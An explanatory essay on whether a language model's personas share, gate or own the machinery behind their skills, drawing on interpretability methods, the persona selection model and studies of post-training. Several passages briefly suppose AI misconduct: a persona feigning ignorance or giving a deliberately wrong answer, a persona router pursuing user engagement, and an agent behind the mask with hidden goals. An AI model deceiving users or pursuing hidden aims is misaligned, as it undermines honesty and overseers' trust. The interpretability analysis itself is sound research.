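# Whether a language model's personas share or own the machinery behind its capabilities

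## Three ways one network could play many characters

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The training text comes from many kinds of people, so the network can write in the voice of a nurse, a pirate or a tax lawyer. A persona is a character whose words the model is producing. The most familiar is the Assistant, the helpful character that people meet in ChatGPT or Claude. To make it, developers first train a network to predict text, which gives them a base model, and then adjust that network in post-training until it plays the Assistant by default. The network can still play other characters, often after a single sentence of instruction.

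Researchers have not settled what changes inside the network when the character changes. A model that can do algebra has components that do the algebra. Every character may use those same components. Alternatively, the active character may determine whether they are used, or some characters may have their own components for algebra.

Suppose a user gives the same model the equation 4x − 7 = 2x + 9 four times, changing only the character it plays. The Assistant sets out the steps and reaches the correct answer, x = 8. A physicist writes 8 in passing. A ten-year-old tries and writes 4. A villain who wants the reader to fail tomorrow's exam writes 6, with a confident but false derivation. The four transcripts show expression, which is what a persona's text reveals, but leave competence, which is what the network can compute, largely open. The child's 4 could come from a network that never computed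 8, or from one that computed it and wrote something else. The two correct answers could come from the same components or from different ones.

### How a transformer produces a token

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. That vector starts the residual stream: the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer holds two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and changing a model's internals, gives the update in two steps, here in slightly simplified notation (*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026)):

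$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$. Both blocks add to the stream, so its content at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks.

The attention block consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For the current token, a head forms a query vector and compares it with a key vector at each earlier position. It then brings in value vectors from those positions, in proportion to how well their keys match the query. When the model is about to write a number after "x =", heads can fetch the relevant information from the positions of 4x, 7, 2x and 9. They can also fetch information from a much earlier sentence such as "You are ten years old", which is how information about the character reaches the calculation.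 In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper on which parts of a language model might count as minds, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate that a prediction at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

Unlike attention heads, feed-forward blocks work only at the current position, according to the appendix to *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025). They combine what the heads have brought in and add associated information stored in their weights. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the program samples the next token from them.

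A model uses the same weights for every token, so in a trivial sense all its personas share the whole network. The physicist's 8 and the child's 4 pass through identical layers, and the character can make a difference only through activations, the numbers that depend on the input. The dispute is about which heads and neurons contribute anything in a given run. A neuron with an activation near zero adds almost nothing to the stream, although the computer still carries out the multiplication. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception to this sharing of weights, because a router sends each token through a few of many feed-forward subnetworks. Even in these models, Beckmann and Butlin note, all tokens go through the same attention layers, and every subnetwork reads from and adds to the same stream.

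Because contributions add up, researchers can study the stream by its directions. A direction is a vector $v$ in the space of activations, and the product $h \cdot v$ measures how far an activation $h$ extends along it. A feature is an interpretable component of an activation, such as "this is about basketball" or "the speaker is a child". Features are usually directions, and researchers often find them with a sparse autoencoder. This tool splits activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once.

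A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with the words "Michael Jordan plays". One attention head carries the *Michael* feature to the position of "Jordan", feed-forward layers merge the two names and retrieve *plays basketball*, and another head carries that to the last position, where the model predicts "basketball". An algebra circuit would process the terms of the equation in a similar way.

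A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations. With enough solved equations as training data, a probe might read 8 from the stream before the model writes any number. This would show that the information is there, but not whether later layers use it. In steering, researchers add or subtract a trait's direction $v$ while the model writes, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They can also ablate, or remove, a component. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists several ways to do this, including setting the component's output to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input.

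Activation patching is more precise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as replacing some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three passes. The first runs "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and the second runs "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but takes the activation at one layer and position from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the change. If the output stays the same, the relevant information was elsewhere. Researchers repeat this across layers, positions and pairs of prompts. For the equation, they could save activations from the physicist's run, paste them into the child's run one place at a time, and see which one changes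 the 4 to an 8.

### Shared, gated and owned machinery

With these tools, we can state the three possibilities fairly precisely. For a persona $p$ that solves the equation, let $C_p$ be the set of components whose removal stops $p$ from solving it.

Shared machinery consists of components that do the same work whichever persona is active. If all the algebra is shared, $C_{\text{Assistant}}$ and $C_{\text{physicist}}$ are the same or nearly the same set, and those components also collect terms and divide 16 by 2 while the model writes as the child or the villain. Beckmann and Butlin suggest something close to this in a footnote, where they say that personas largely share circuitry and a few directions adjust how it operates.

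Owned machinery consists of components that do a task for one persona and not for others. In the strong form, the physicist and the Assistant both reach 8, but they use different parts of the network. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) states the general idea most directly, treating personas as "pre-existing circuits" that can be isolated by pruning away the rest of the network. But the paper opens by comparing personas to a child who is polite to a teacher and jokes with friends by reconfiguring one underlying cognitive system, which suggests shared machinery. And a separate subnetwork for a persona's manner would not imply a separate one for its algebra.

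Gated machinery lies between these. The personas share the components, but the active persona can leave them unused or keep their result out of the output. If they go unused, the instruction to be ten years old alters the stream early on, the algebra circuit doesn't activate, and no 8 arises anywhere in the run. If only the result is kept out, the circuit runs and 8 is present in the stream, but later components steer the output to another number.

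An example from Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) in *The Persona Selection Model*, a long post from the AI company Anthropic, helps distinguish these possibilities. They imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong, may have shared the mistake or been unable to write the character any better, or may have had some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. If the author knew better, the example corresponds to a computation that runs but isn't expressed. If the author didn't know, it corresponds to a gap in competence, which would affect every persona and so has no bearing on gating. To represent a computation that never runs, we can add an author who could have recalled the right figure but didn't think of it while absorbed in writing a muddled character.

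Marks and colleagues also describe two personas: Alice, whose knowledge reaches 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains the model to answer questions well in general but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who pretends not to know, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no persona is lying because Bob does not know about them.

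What a character would know or intend is weak evidence about what the network computed, so one has to look at the activations to tell whether it retrieved a fact and suppressed it or never retrieved it. Bob doesn't know the 2024 results, but the network might write him convincingly by retrieving them, placing them after 2020 and leaving them out. The network can also write Alice's lie that she doesn't know the results without ever retrieving a medal table. Similarly, the villain needs a wrong answer to the equation, and almost any number is wrong, so the network could supply a 6 without having found the 8.

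The hypotheses then differ in what they predict for the four runs.

| Hypothesis | Remove a component that does the algebra | Steer a trait, for example from physicist towards child | A persona answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | The Assistant and the physicist both fail, to about the same degree | Tone and vocabulary change; accuracy holds unless the push is strong enough to damage the text | The network lacks the competence, and the other personas fail on the same problem |
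| Gated, computation never runs | The Assistant and the physicist both fail; the child's answers hardly change | Accuracy falls, and the correct answer also disappears from the activations | A probe finds no 8 in the child's run; patching from the physicist's run can supply it |
| Gated, answer not expressed | The Assistant and the physicist both fail; any trace of 8 also disappears from the child's and villain's runs | The written answer changes while the correct one stays in the activations | A probe reads 8 although the text says 4 or 6 |
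| Owned | The physicist fails and the Assistant still succeeds, or the reverse | Different components take over, and accuracy moves to whatever level they support | The persona's own components err or are missing; patching from another persona may have no effect |

The first column is the most useful for distinguishing shared machinery from owned machinery, but it works only with two personas that both solve the problem, because removal can't take away an answer the child never gave. The last column matters most for the two kinds of gating, and the child and the villain are the useful cases there. The row for unexpressed answers overlaps with sharing, since the algebra runs for every persona and the persona affects only the output.

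Each of these signs can mislead on its own. Setting a component's output to zero can push the stream into a state that never occurs in normal use. Every persona then fails, which looks like sharing even if the component had little to do with algebra. If the Assistant still works after a removal because spare components take over, the result looks like ownership. A probe that finds no 8 may have missed one in an unfamiliar format. Steering too hard makes all of the model's writing worse, so a drop in accuracy is then only weak evidence about gates.

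Gated machinery can be hard to tell from owned machinery. Beckmann and Butlin use the term "gateway features" for single directions that open or close access to many paths of inference already present in the weights. If only the villain ever opens a path, that path is in practice the villain's own. Researchers can test this by opening the gate artificially while another character is active. If the path then works normally, it was shared but gated. One network could also combine all three arrangements, sharing its arithmetic, gating its recall of facts and keeping a few components for one character's way of speaking.

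### The persona selection model

The persona selection model, described in a post by Marks and colleagues, is the most developed account of how a language model comes to play characters. They do not claim the idea is new, since earlier writers had discussed it for several years. Anthropic's short summary, *The persona selection model*, compares a persona to Hamlet, whose psychology we can discuss although he is not real, and distinguishes the persona from the AI system that produces it.

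In its formal version, *the persona selection model* starts from a distribution over personas that the network learns in its first stage of training. Post-training updates this distribution, with each training example as a piece of evidence. When developers train on a response $y$ to an input $x$, hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted $y$ gain weight and those that predicted something else lose it. In the notation of probability theory,

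$$P(\text{persona} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{persona}) \, P(\text{persona})$$

The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation keeps shifting it. One can predict the system's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do.

The persona selection model describes which character appears but specifies little about the network's components. *R$^2$A* (2026), a paper on training models to use personas well, makes this gap explicit by separating the probability of selecting a persona state $z$ given the task from the probability of a particular output given that state. According to the paper, this split is functional and does not require separate modules. A network could therefore fit the persona selection model whether its machinery for algebra is shared, gated or owned.

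One of the persona selection model's own clarifications leaves all three possibilities open. No character in ordinary text knows Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so that skill has to come from post-training. On the persona selection model, the network learns that the Assistant knows the syntax. Whether a pirate character could use it too depends on how the new components work. They might work for any character, be usable by any character but switched on only for the Assistant, or be able to work only for the Assistant.

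Marks and colleagues also ask whether the Assistant persona accounts for all of the system's agency. They use "agency" to mean roughly preferring some future states, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring those states about. They sketch several views, but these concern goals more than skills, so we partly have to infer what each implies for the equation.

On the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulation engine and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. Marks and colleagues suggest a more mechanical version, in which "persona submodules" contain the logic for simulating personas and power all agentic behaviour, while other circuitry has no agency. Personas would most naturally share the circuitry for arithmetic. Their description leaves open whether each character has its own submodule. If so, personas own at least the part of the network that forms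 their aims. If the submodules instead work together as a general simulator that takes a character description as input, personas own little. A reader commenting on the post quoted a description of such a general simulator from *AI 2027*, a scenario about the future of AI. In it, "author simulator" circuitry can imitate any author, and other circuitry selects which author properties to feed into it. Post-training then fixes some of those inputs, such as "helpful" and "honest".

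The router view adds a mechanism, developed in post-training, for choosing which persona to enact. Marks and colleagues depict it as a small creature working a carousel of masks. A model trained to hold users' attention might keep a stock of Assistant personas, estimate how bored the user is and swap personas when the estimate gets too high. The system would then pursue engagement even if no persona had that goal. This persona router differs from the router in a mixture-of-experts model, which chooses subnetworks for single tokens. The router view implies that something outside the characters selects which one the model enacts. It fits gating well, since a switch from the physicist to the child could also block access to the algebra. But it doesn't specify what machinery each persona uses, so each could have its own.

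The masked shoggoth view, named after an alien monster in horror fiction, holds that the network itself has agency, possibly with inscrutable goals, and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Competence then belongs to the network, and the characters display it. We would then expect the characters to share the same machinery for algebra, though a character may fail to express the result. A wrong answer from a child character would be very little evidence of what the system can do.

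The actor view also places an agent behind the character, but this agent is another persona with a human-like psychology. A faithful actor plays the character as realistically as possible, while an unfaithful one uses the role for its own goals, as if an actor playing Hamlet used the part to argue for higher actors' pay. In the equation example, an actor who knows algebra could be playing a child who doesn't. This again suggests that the network computes the answer without expressing it. The skill may also belong to the actor's persona, in which case two characters with the same actor would share machinery that a character with a different actor lacks.

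Marks and colleagues write that they are "genuinely uncertain which of these perspectives best matches reality", and that the answer may change as training methods change. One of them added in the comments that these views are a few points on a spectrum, which also includes persona routers, however simple or sophisticated.

### Persona space

Beckmann and Butlin offer a more geometric picture. They start from persona vectors, directions in the residual stream that correspond to personality traits, and propose that these jointly form a persona space. A character's general disposition is then a position in that space, given by its coordinates along $k$ persona vectors:

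$$c(h) = (h \cdot v_1, \; h \cdot v_2, \; \dots, \; h \cdot v_k)$$

The hypothesis is informative only if $k$ is far smaller than the number of dimensions in the stream. Otherwise it just means that characters differ in some way. If $k$ is small, the physicist, the child and the villain differ in a few numbers that every later component can take as input.

Such a space fits shared and gated machinery well, because one circuit can respond differently to different coordinates. It does not rule out ownership, since a component might become active only in one part of the space. A further hypothesis in the same paper is that the space contains distinct regions that the model tends to settle into and stay in, each corresponding to a coherent character. Ownership would then be fairly exact, because a component could belong to one region, but it would be hard to say which character owns a component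 if characters blend into one another.

Beckmann and Butlin also ask how deeply these coordinates influence the network. A persona might only filter judgements that the network forms in the same way for every character, or it might change the judgements themselves. If it only filters them, an 8 is present in the stream whichever character is speaking, but if it changes them, the child's run may contain no 8.

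They use the word "persona" more narrowly than usual, only for stable profiles that recur and can be identified again. They count many characters as mere roles, which are shallower patterns on top of a persona. In their example, a model can imitate Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona. On that reading, the ten-year-old whom a user calls up with one sentence may be the Assistant putting on a child's voice, and any algebra behind the answer 4 would be the Assistant's.

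## Why training favours shared parameters

Training determines which components each character uses; developers don't assign them. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the next word of the text more probable, and repeats this over trillions of words. This process could produce any of the three arrangements, but it should produce shared parameters more easily, because the network has a limited number of weights and each character supplies a limited amount of text.

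### The cost in parameters

Suppose that a skill such as algebra takes $c$ parameters (another word for weights), that one persona's traits take $r$, and that the network plays $N$ personas. With a single copy of the skill for everyone, the total is

$$c + Nr,$$

and with a separate copy for each persona it is

$$N(c + r).$$

Suppose $c$ is 100 million, $r$ is 4,096 and $N$ is 1,000. This value of $r$ gives each persona one direction in a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, and the other two values are round guesses. Sharing then takes about 104 million parameters and ownership about 100 billion, which is more than the whole of Llama 3 70B. The totals differ by $(N-1)c$, so sharing takes fewer parameters whenever there is more than one persona.

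This argument counts against ownership but hardly bears on gating, because giving each persona a gate the size of another direction would only raise the total from 104 million parameters to about 108 million. The argument is also much weaker against two copies than against a thousand. A network with one algebra circuit for the Assistant and another for all other personas would use an extra 100 million parameters, about 0.14% of Llama 3 70B. Standard training doesn't directly penalize the number of parameters used. The only drawback of a duplicate is that its weights could have helped with other predictions, and a large network may have room for a few duplicates.

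Engineers who want several personas in one system sometimes design them to share most of their parameters. The method in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) gives each persona its own adapter, a small set of added weights, on top of a frozen base model that they all share. Each adapter initially has no effect, so every persona starts out as the base model. Ordinary training doesn't impose this layout, although some training methods do force a skill into chosen parameters.

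### The cost in data

A shared circuit also learns a skill from more examples than a circuit owned by one persona. Training updates a shared arithmetic circuit whenever a nurse, a tax lawyer or a pirate in the text works out a sum. A circuit that runs only for the pirate learns only from the pirate's sums, and the text contains few of those.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes this more exact. It measures learning by the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct output. If a rule lowers the loss by $\Delta$ bits on one part of the data, and that part makes up a share $\pi$ of the whole, learning the rule lowers the average loss by about $\pi\Delta$. This holds for any division of the data into parts that don't overlap, so we can take each part to be one persona's text. Suppose algebra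 comes up in 1% of examples and 1,000 personas use it equally often. Shared algebra lowers the average loss by $0.01\Delta$. One persona's private algebra uses the same 100 million parameters but lowers the average loss by $0.00001\Delta$, a thousandth as much.

The gap matters more if the skill has many parts. Donoway and colleagues compare this to collecting a full set of coupons. A learner who needs to see each of $n$ equally common concepts at least once needs roughly $n \ln n$ examples. For 100 concepts, the exact formula gives an expected number of about 519. For a shared circuit, those 519 examples could come from anywhere in the training text, while separate circuits would need about 519 from every persona. These are toy models, as the paper acknowledges, and real networks don't learn so neatly. Still, it is hard to see how splitting the examples among personas could help.

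A character that a user has just invented cannot have its own machinery, because no training text has shaped a component for it. If a user asks for a lighthouse keeper on Neptune who solves equations, any algebra the keeper does must rely on machinery that the network learned while predicting other people's writing.

### Superposition and interference

Networks can pack their contents more tightly than the parameter count above assumed. In superposition, a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in very small networks. The set-up, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes it, compresses a list of features $f$ into a shorter vector $x = Wf$ and then tries to recover them with $f' = \text{ReLU}(W^T x + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If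 $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the recovered value works out as

$$f'_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The sum in the middle is interference, the contribution of other features to feature $i$. It vanishes if the directions are at right angles, because every product $w_i \cdot w_j$ is then zero.

With five features and two dimensions, the toy network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so a fully active feature makes each neighbour look about 31% active. The bias $b_i$ can subtract a small error like that, but not the larger errors that arise when several features are active at once. If features are each active independently on 1% of inputs,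 any given pair is active together on only one input in 10,000, so the overlap rarely causes these larger errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, generalises that frequent or important features tend to receive directions with less overlap, while rare ones can be packed together with less error.

A model writes one character's words at a time, so features for a pirate's manner and features for a tax lawyer's manner should seldom be active together. Their directions could therefore overlap heavily with little interference. Algebra comes up for many characters, and an error in one step carries over to the next, so features for algebra should get directions that overlap less with those of other features.

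Superposition also complicates the idea of a separate circuit. The toy networks could calculate with overlapping features in limited cases, such as computing an absolute value. *Toy Models of Superposition* hypothesises that real networks are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", and suggests that superposition may help to explain how mixture-of-experts models perform. If the hypothesis is right, the pirate's circuit and the physicist's can use the same neuron and still be distinct. Finding the same neurons active for both characters would then be weaker evidence of shared machinery, and the figure of 100 billion parameters would overstate how many parameters separate circuits need. The data argument would still hold, because a circuit that serves only one character has to learn from that character's text.

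### When separate storage pays

We can put these costs into one rough condition. Let $\pi$ again be a persona's share of the training text, and let $\delta$ be the average number of bits that a private component saves on that text, compared with what shared machinery would manage. Let $\kappa$ be the loss that the component causes elsewhere, through interference and through the weights it takes up. A private component lowers the total loss only if

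$$\pi\delta > \kappa.$$

For ordinary algebra $\delta$ is close to zero, because a physicist and a lawyer use the same algebra. Even a very common persona therefore gains almost nothing from having its own parameters for algebra.

But suppose a wizard in a long series of novels casts spells in an invented language, and no other author's text teaches its grammar. Only the wizard would use the component for that language in the training text, so $N$ is 1 and the two formulas agree. The component might still work for the pirate if a user asked the pirate for a spell, in which case the wizard never owned it in the strict sense.

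The network also has to memorise some facts about characters, such as Sherlock Holmes's address, 221B Baker Street, because no general rule produces them. But a physicist can also know where Holmes lives, so training favours making the address available to whichever persona is speaking. Storing the address separately from other facts doesn't restrict it to the Holmes persona.

The strongest argument for ownership comes from characters whose correct outputs conflict. A Londoner calls the storey at street level the ground floor, while a New Yorker calls it the first floor. If both supply equal amounts of text, a circuit with no information about the speaker can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of one bit each time. A single direction that favours the right phrase would be enough to avoid that loss.

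Other conflicts start earlier in the computation. The ten-year-old who answered 4 to 4x − 7 = 2x + 9 may have dropped the 2x and solved 4x = 16. To predict that mistake, the network needs the child's version of one step, but it can use the same addition and division it uses for the physicist for the rest. An ancient astronomer who calculates the planets' positions using epicycles differs from a modern one at nearly every step. Separate machinery would be worth learning for the ancient astronomer, provided the training text contained enough worked examples.

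### Reuse after pre-training

The argument so far concerns pre-training, when the text comes from many characters. Post-training concentrates on the Assistant, and Marks and colleagues argue that it mostly reuses the machinery for simulating characters. This machinery is easy to repurpose because a base model has already learned to model many agents who pursue goals in varied circumstances. Nearly all post-training data are dialogues between a user and an assistant, and developers train for behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly show. Adjusting a character that the network can already simulate is a simple way to fit such data, and Marks and colleagues expect deep learning to do this rather than build new agency from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the forelimb bones of a common ancestor to different uses across vertebrates rather than giving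 the same animal a second, independently evolved set.

In the analogy, the bat's wings replaced the ancestral forelimbs. Post-training might likewise alter components that the pirate and the physicist still depend on, so reuse alone doesn't guarantee that other characters keep their skills. The argument is also about agency, and extending it to algebra requires further argument.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) offers some support. It reports that probes for emotion did as well on base models as on versions trained to follow instructions. The later training rearranged the geometry of this information but did not create it. This finding concerns what a network represents, so it is only indirect evidence about what it can do.

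### Whether post-training creates capabilities

If post-training teaches nothing new, the Assistant's skills all come from a network that learned them from many authors. According to Marks and colleagues, developers commonly hold a similar view, that post-training mainly elicits abilities the base model already had. For example, a base model has seen both good and bad code and can write either, and post-training makes it write the good kind.

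Marks and colleagues cite evidence for and against the elicitation view. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are uncommon in pre-training data, which fits this view. By contrast, small models that Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned, or trained further, on difficult chess puzzles appeared to acquire the ability from scratch. These results are compatible, since building a skill after pre-training may be hard but still possible, at least in a small model that starts with little ability.

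An older result also favours creation. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) fine-tuned models of 28 million and 125 million parameters on between a thousand and a million examples, and they learned to propose legal chess moves and solve chess problems. The smaller model has fewer parameters than the 100 million assumed above for algebra alone. If a skill needs so few parameters, $c$ may be much smaller than assumed, and a second copy may need correspondingly fewer parameters.

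Donoway, Joren and colleagues offer a way to measure the difference. Their excess description length adds up the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, then subtracts what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model before example $i$, and $\theta^*$ is the model at the end of training. The result is how much information, in bits, the model has absorbed and can apply to new cases. Picking one character out of 1,000 that a network can already play takes about 10 bits, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Teaching it a new branch of mathematics should take far more bits.

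Experiments support this. *Bits That Count* finds that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance, and a single example is sometimes enough to elicit much of the capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands can recover 95%. So few parameters could hardly contain the skill itself. These counts are about the same size as $r$ in the example above, which fits the picture of a small adjustment to large shared machinery.

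In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that capabilities correspond to directions in a small subspace, and that researchers can transfer these directions from one model to another.

The same training can affect different base models differently, however. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on just 29 written-out solutions from a stronger model brought out substantial reasoning in a model with 32 billion parameters, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse. Presumably the largest model already had some reasoning ability for the training to elicit.

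Most of the current dispute is about reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a program or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from a standard form of this training that keeps the model near its starting point. If $p_0$ is the base model's distribution over responses and $R$ the reward, the ideal result is

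$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to the base. For a response that starts out 1,000 times rarer than its rival to draw level, its reward must be higher by $\beta \ln 1000$, or about 6.9$\beta$. This has the same form as the update in the persona selection model: both reweight what is already there. Li and Liu speak of creation only when training brings within reach a behaviour that the base model could not produce in any practical number of attempts.

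Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested where that boundary lies using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Starting from 71234, the first gives 12347 and the second then gives 42347. Each problem combined two to four operations, with both kinds included. Qu gave small models different amounts of practice, then trained them all with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table shows the share of new problems that two of the models solved in a single attempt, before and after reinforcement learning.

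| Practice before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation, then 300 combined problems | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| Both operations, then 100 combined problems | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% |

Qwen could do each operation perfectly but learned nothing until it had seen them combined. Gemma did learn, perhaps because, according to the training logs, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning apparently needs an occasional success to reinforce, as Li and Liu's formula implies. But it can turn a very rare success into a dependable skill, and whether that counts as elicitation or creation depends partly on how one defines the two terms.

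In the same experiment, models trained on the second operation only within combined problems could use it in some of those problems, but scored between 0% and 1% when asked to perform it alone. A network can therefore have a skill that works in the context where it was learned but not in another. Qu varied the type of problem, not the character, but a skill that a model practised only as the Assistant might be tied to the Assistant in the same way.

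### Reinforcement learning on a single character

Large-scale reinforcement learning removes much of the pressure towards sharing. Almost all of the text in this training belongs to the Assistant, so in the data argument $\pi$ is close to 1 for the Assistant and close to 0 for every other character. A new skill that works only for the Assistant earns the same reward as one that works for every character. The parameter argument is weak here, because one extra copy takes few parameters. The remaining pressure towards sharing comes from the advantage of starting from existing machinery. If training improves a circuit that the physicist also uses, the physicist should improve too.

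Researchers disagree about how much of what a model learns at this stage is new. As Qu recounts, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models often catch up with their trained versions if both get enough attempts at each problem, which suggests that training draws out abilities the base model already has. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines models that use a search tool. Some of its questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77 at least once and the trained model solved 81.

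Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training expanded what the model can do, but the trained model solved only five questions that the original missed, and it missed one that the original solved. On 100 mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, each model solved three that the other missed, so differences of a few questions can arise by chance. They also trace the gain to a reweighting of strategies that the original model already had.

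*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in another search agent, whose trained version did better with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen. But sixteen attempts are few, and the starting model might have caught up if given more.

These comparisons test the same model before and after training, so they cannot show whether a pirate persona would have gained as much as the Assistant. Looking at which weights changed may not show it either. *Beyond the Lottery Ticket*, a researcher's blog post, cites a 2025 finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes as little as 5–30% of a model's parameters. The post adds preliminary evidence that training a random selection of parameters can work as well as training all of them. If that holds up, we can't identify a module that belongs to the Assistant from which weights changed.

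Marks and colleagues expect the case for elicitation to weaken as post-training grows. They add that post-training grew substantially in 2025, but their impression is that the persona selection model did not become worse at predicting behaviour. That impression is about the Assistant's behaviour and doesn't settle which components produce that behaviour. The arguments so far suggest that the Assistant is most likely to own skills that the model learned late, through heavy training of the Assistant, and that rarely appear in the pretraining text.

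## Probes of several characters' beliefs at once

Arguments about training can suggest whether personas share machinery or have their own, but only measurements inside a network can show which is true. Many of these measurements use stories, because a network that continues a story has to track several characters at once. Marks and colleagues describe a base model continuing a passage about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the passage plausibly, the model has to distinguish the fact that David wants the job from what each character knows about it.

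Linda and David are characters in the text but not personas, because the model isn't speaking as either of them. If someone asks a chat model what Linda believes, the Assistant persona answers. Studies of such stories can show whether a network uses the same components to represent several characters' beliefs, but this is only indirect evidence about personas. Experiments on models that answer differently as "Alice" and as "Bob" give more direct evidence.

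### What a false-belief story requires

Maya puts a key in the drawer while Tom watches, and then leaves the room. Tom moves the key to the shelf. Where will Maya look for the key when she comes back? The right answer is the drawer, where she left it. Psychologists have given children stories like this since the 1980s, and the best-known version is the Sally-Anne test.

Let $s_t$ be the key's location after event $t$, and let $b_t(c)$ be the place where character $c$ believes it to be. Then

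$$b_t(c) = \begin{cases} s_t & \text{if } c \text{ sees event } t, \\ b_{t-1}(c) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

| Event | Key's location | Tom's belief | Maya's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya puts the key in the drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Tom moves it while Maya is away | shelf | shelf | drawer |

To answer questions about where each character thinks an object is, the network must store the words "drawer" and "shelf", bind each place to the right name, and use the name in the question to retrieve the right place. It could update every character's beliefs while reading, or store the events along with who saw them and work out a character's belief only when asked.

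A network could also pass this test by naming the first place mentioned in the story, so researchers use matched pairs of stories. If Maya watches Tom through the window in the second version, the right answer becomes the shelf, though nearly all the words stay the same.

### Binding a name to a fact

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied binding in texts that didn't involve beliefs. They gave a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model short texts that placed, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lived in. The pairing of Bob with Thailand exists only in the text, so the network has to hold it in its activations.

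Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the network adds a label, which they call a binding ID, to each name and to the country that goes with it. For the pair numbered $k$, with name $e$ and country $a$, the activations would be

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

The first term identifies the person or thing, and the second labels the pair it belongs to. To answer a question about Bob, the network looks for the country whose label matches his.

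To test this, they estimated the difference between the first and second labels from 500 samples and swapped the labels on the two countries. If the proposal is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok. Accuracy, measured against the original text, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they also swapped the labels on the names, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference. Damage to the network could explain the fall in accuracy but not the recovery.

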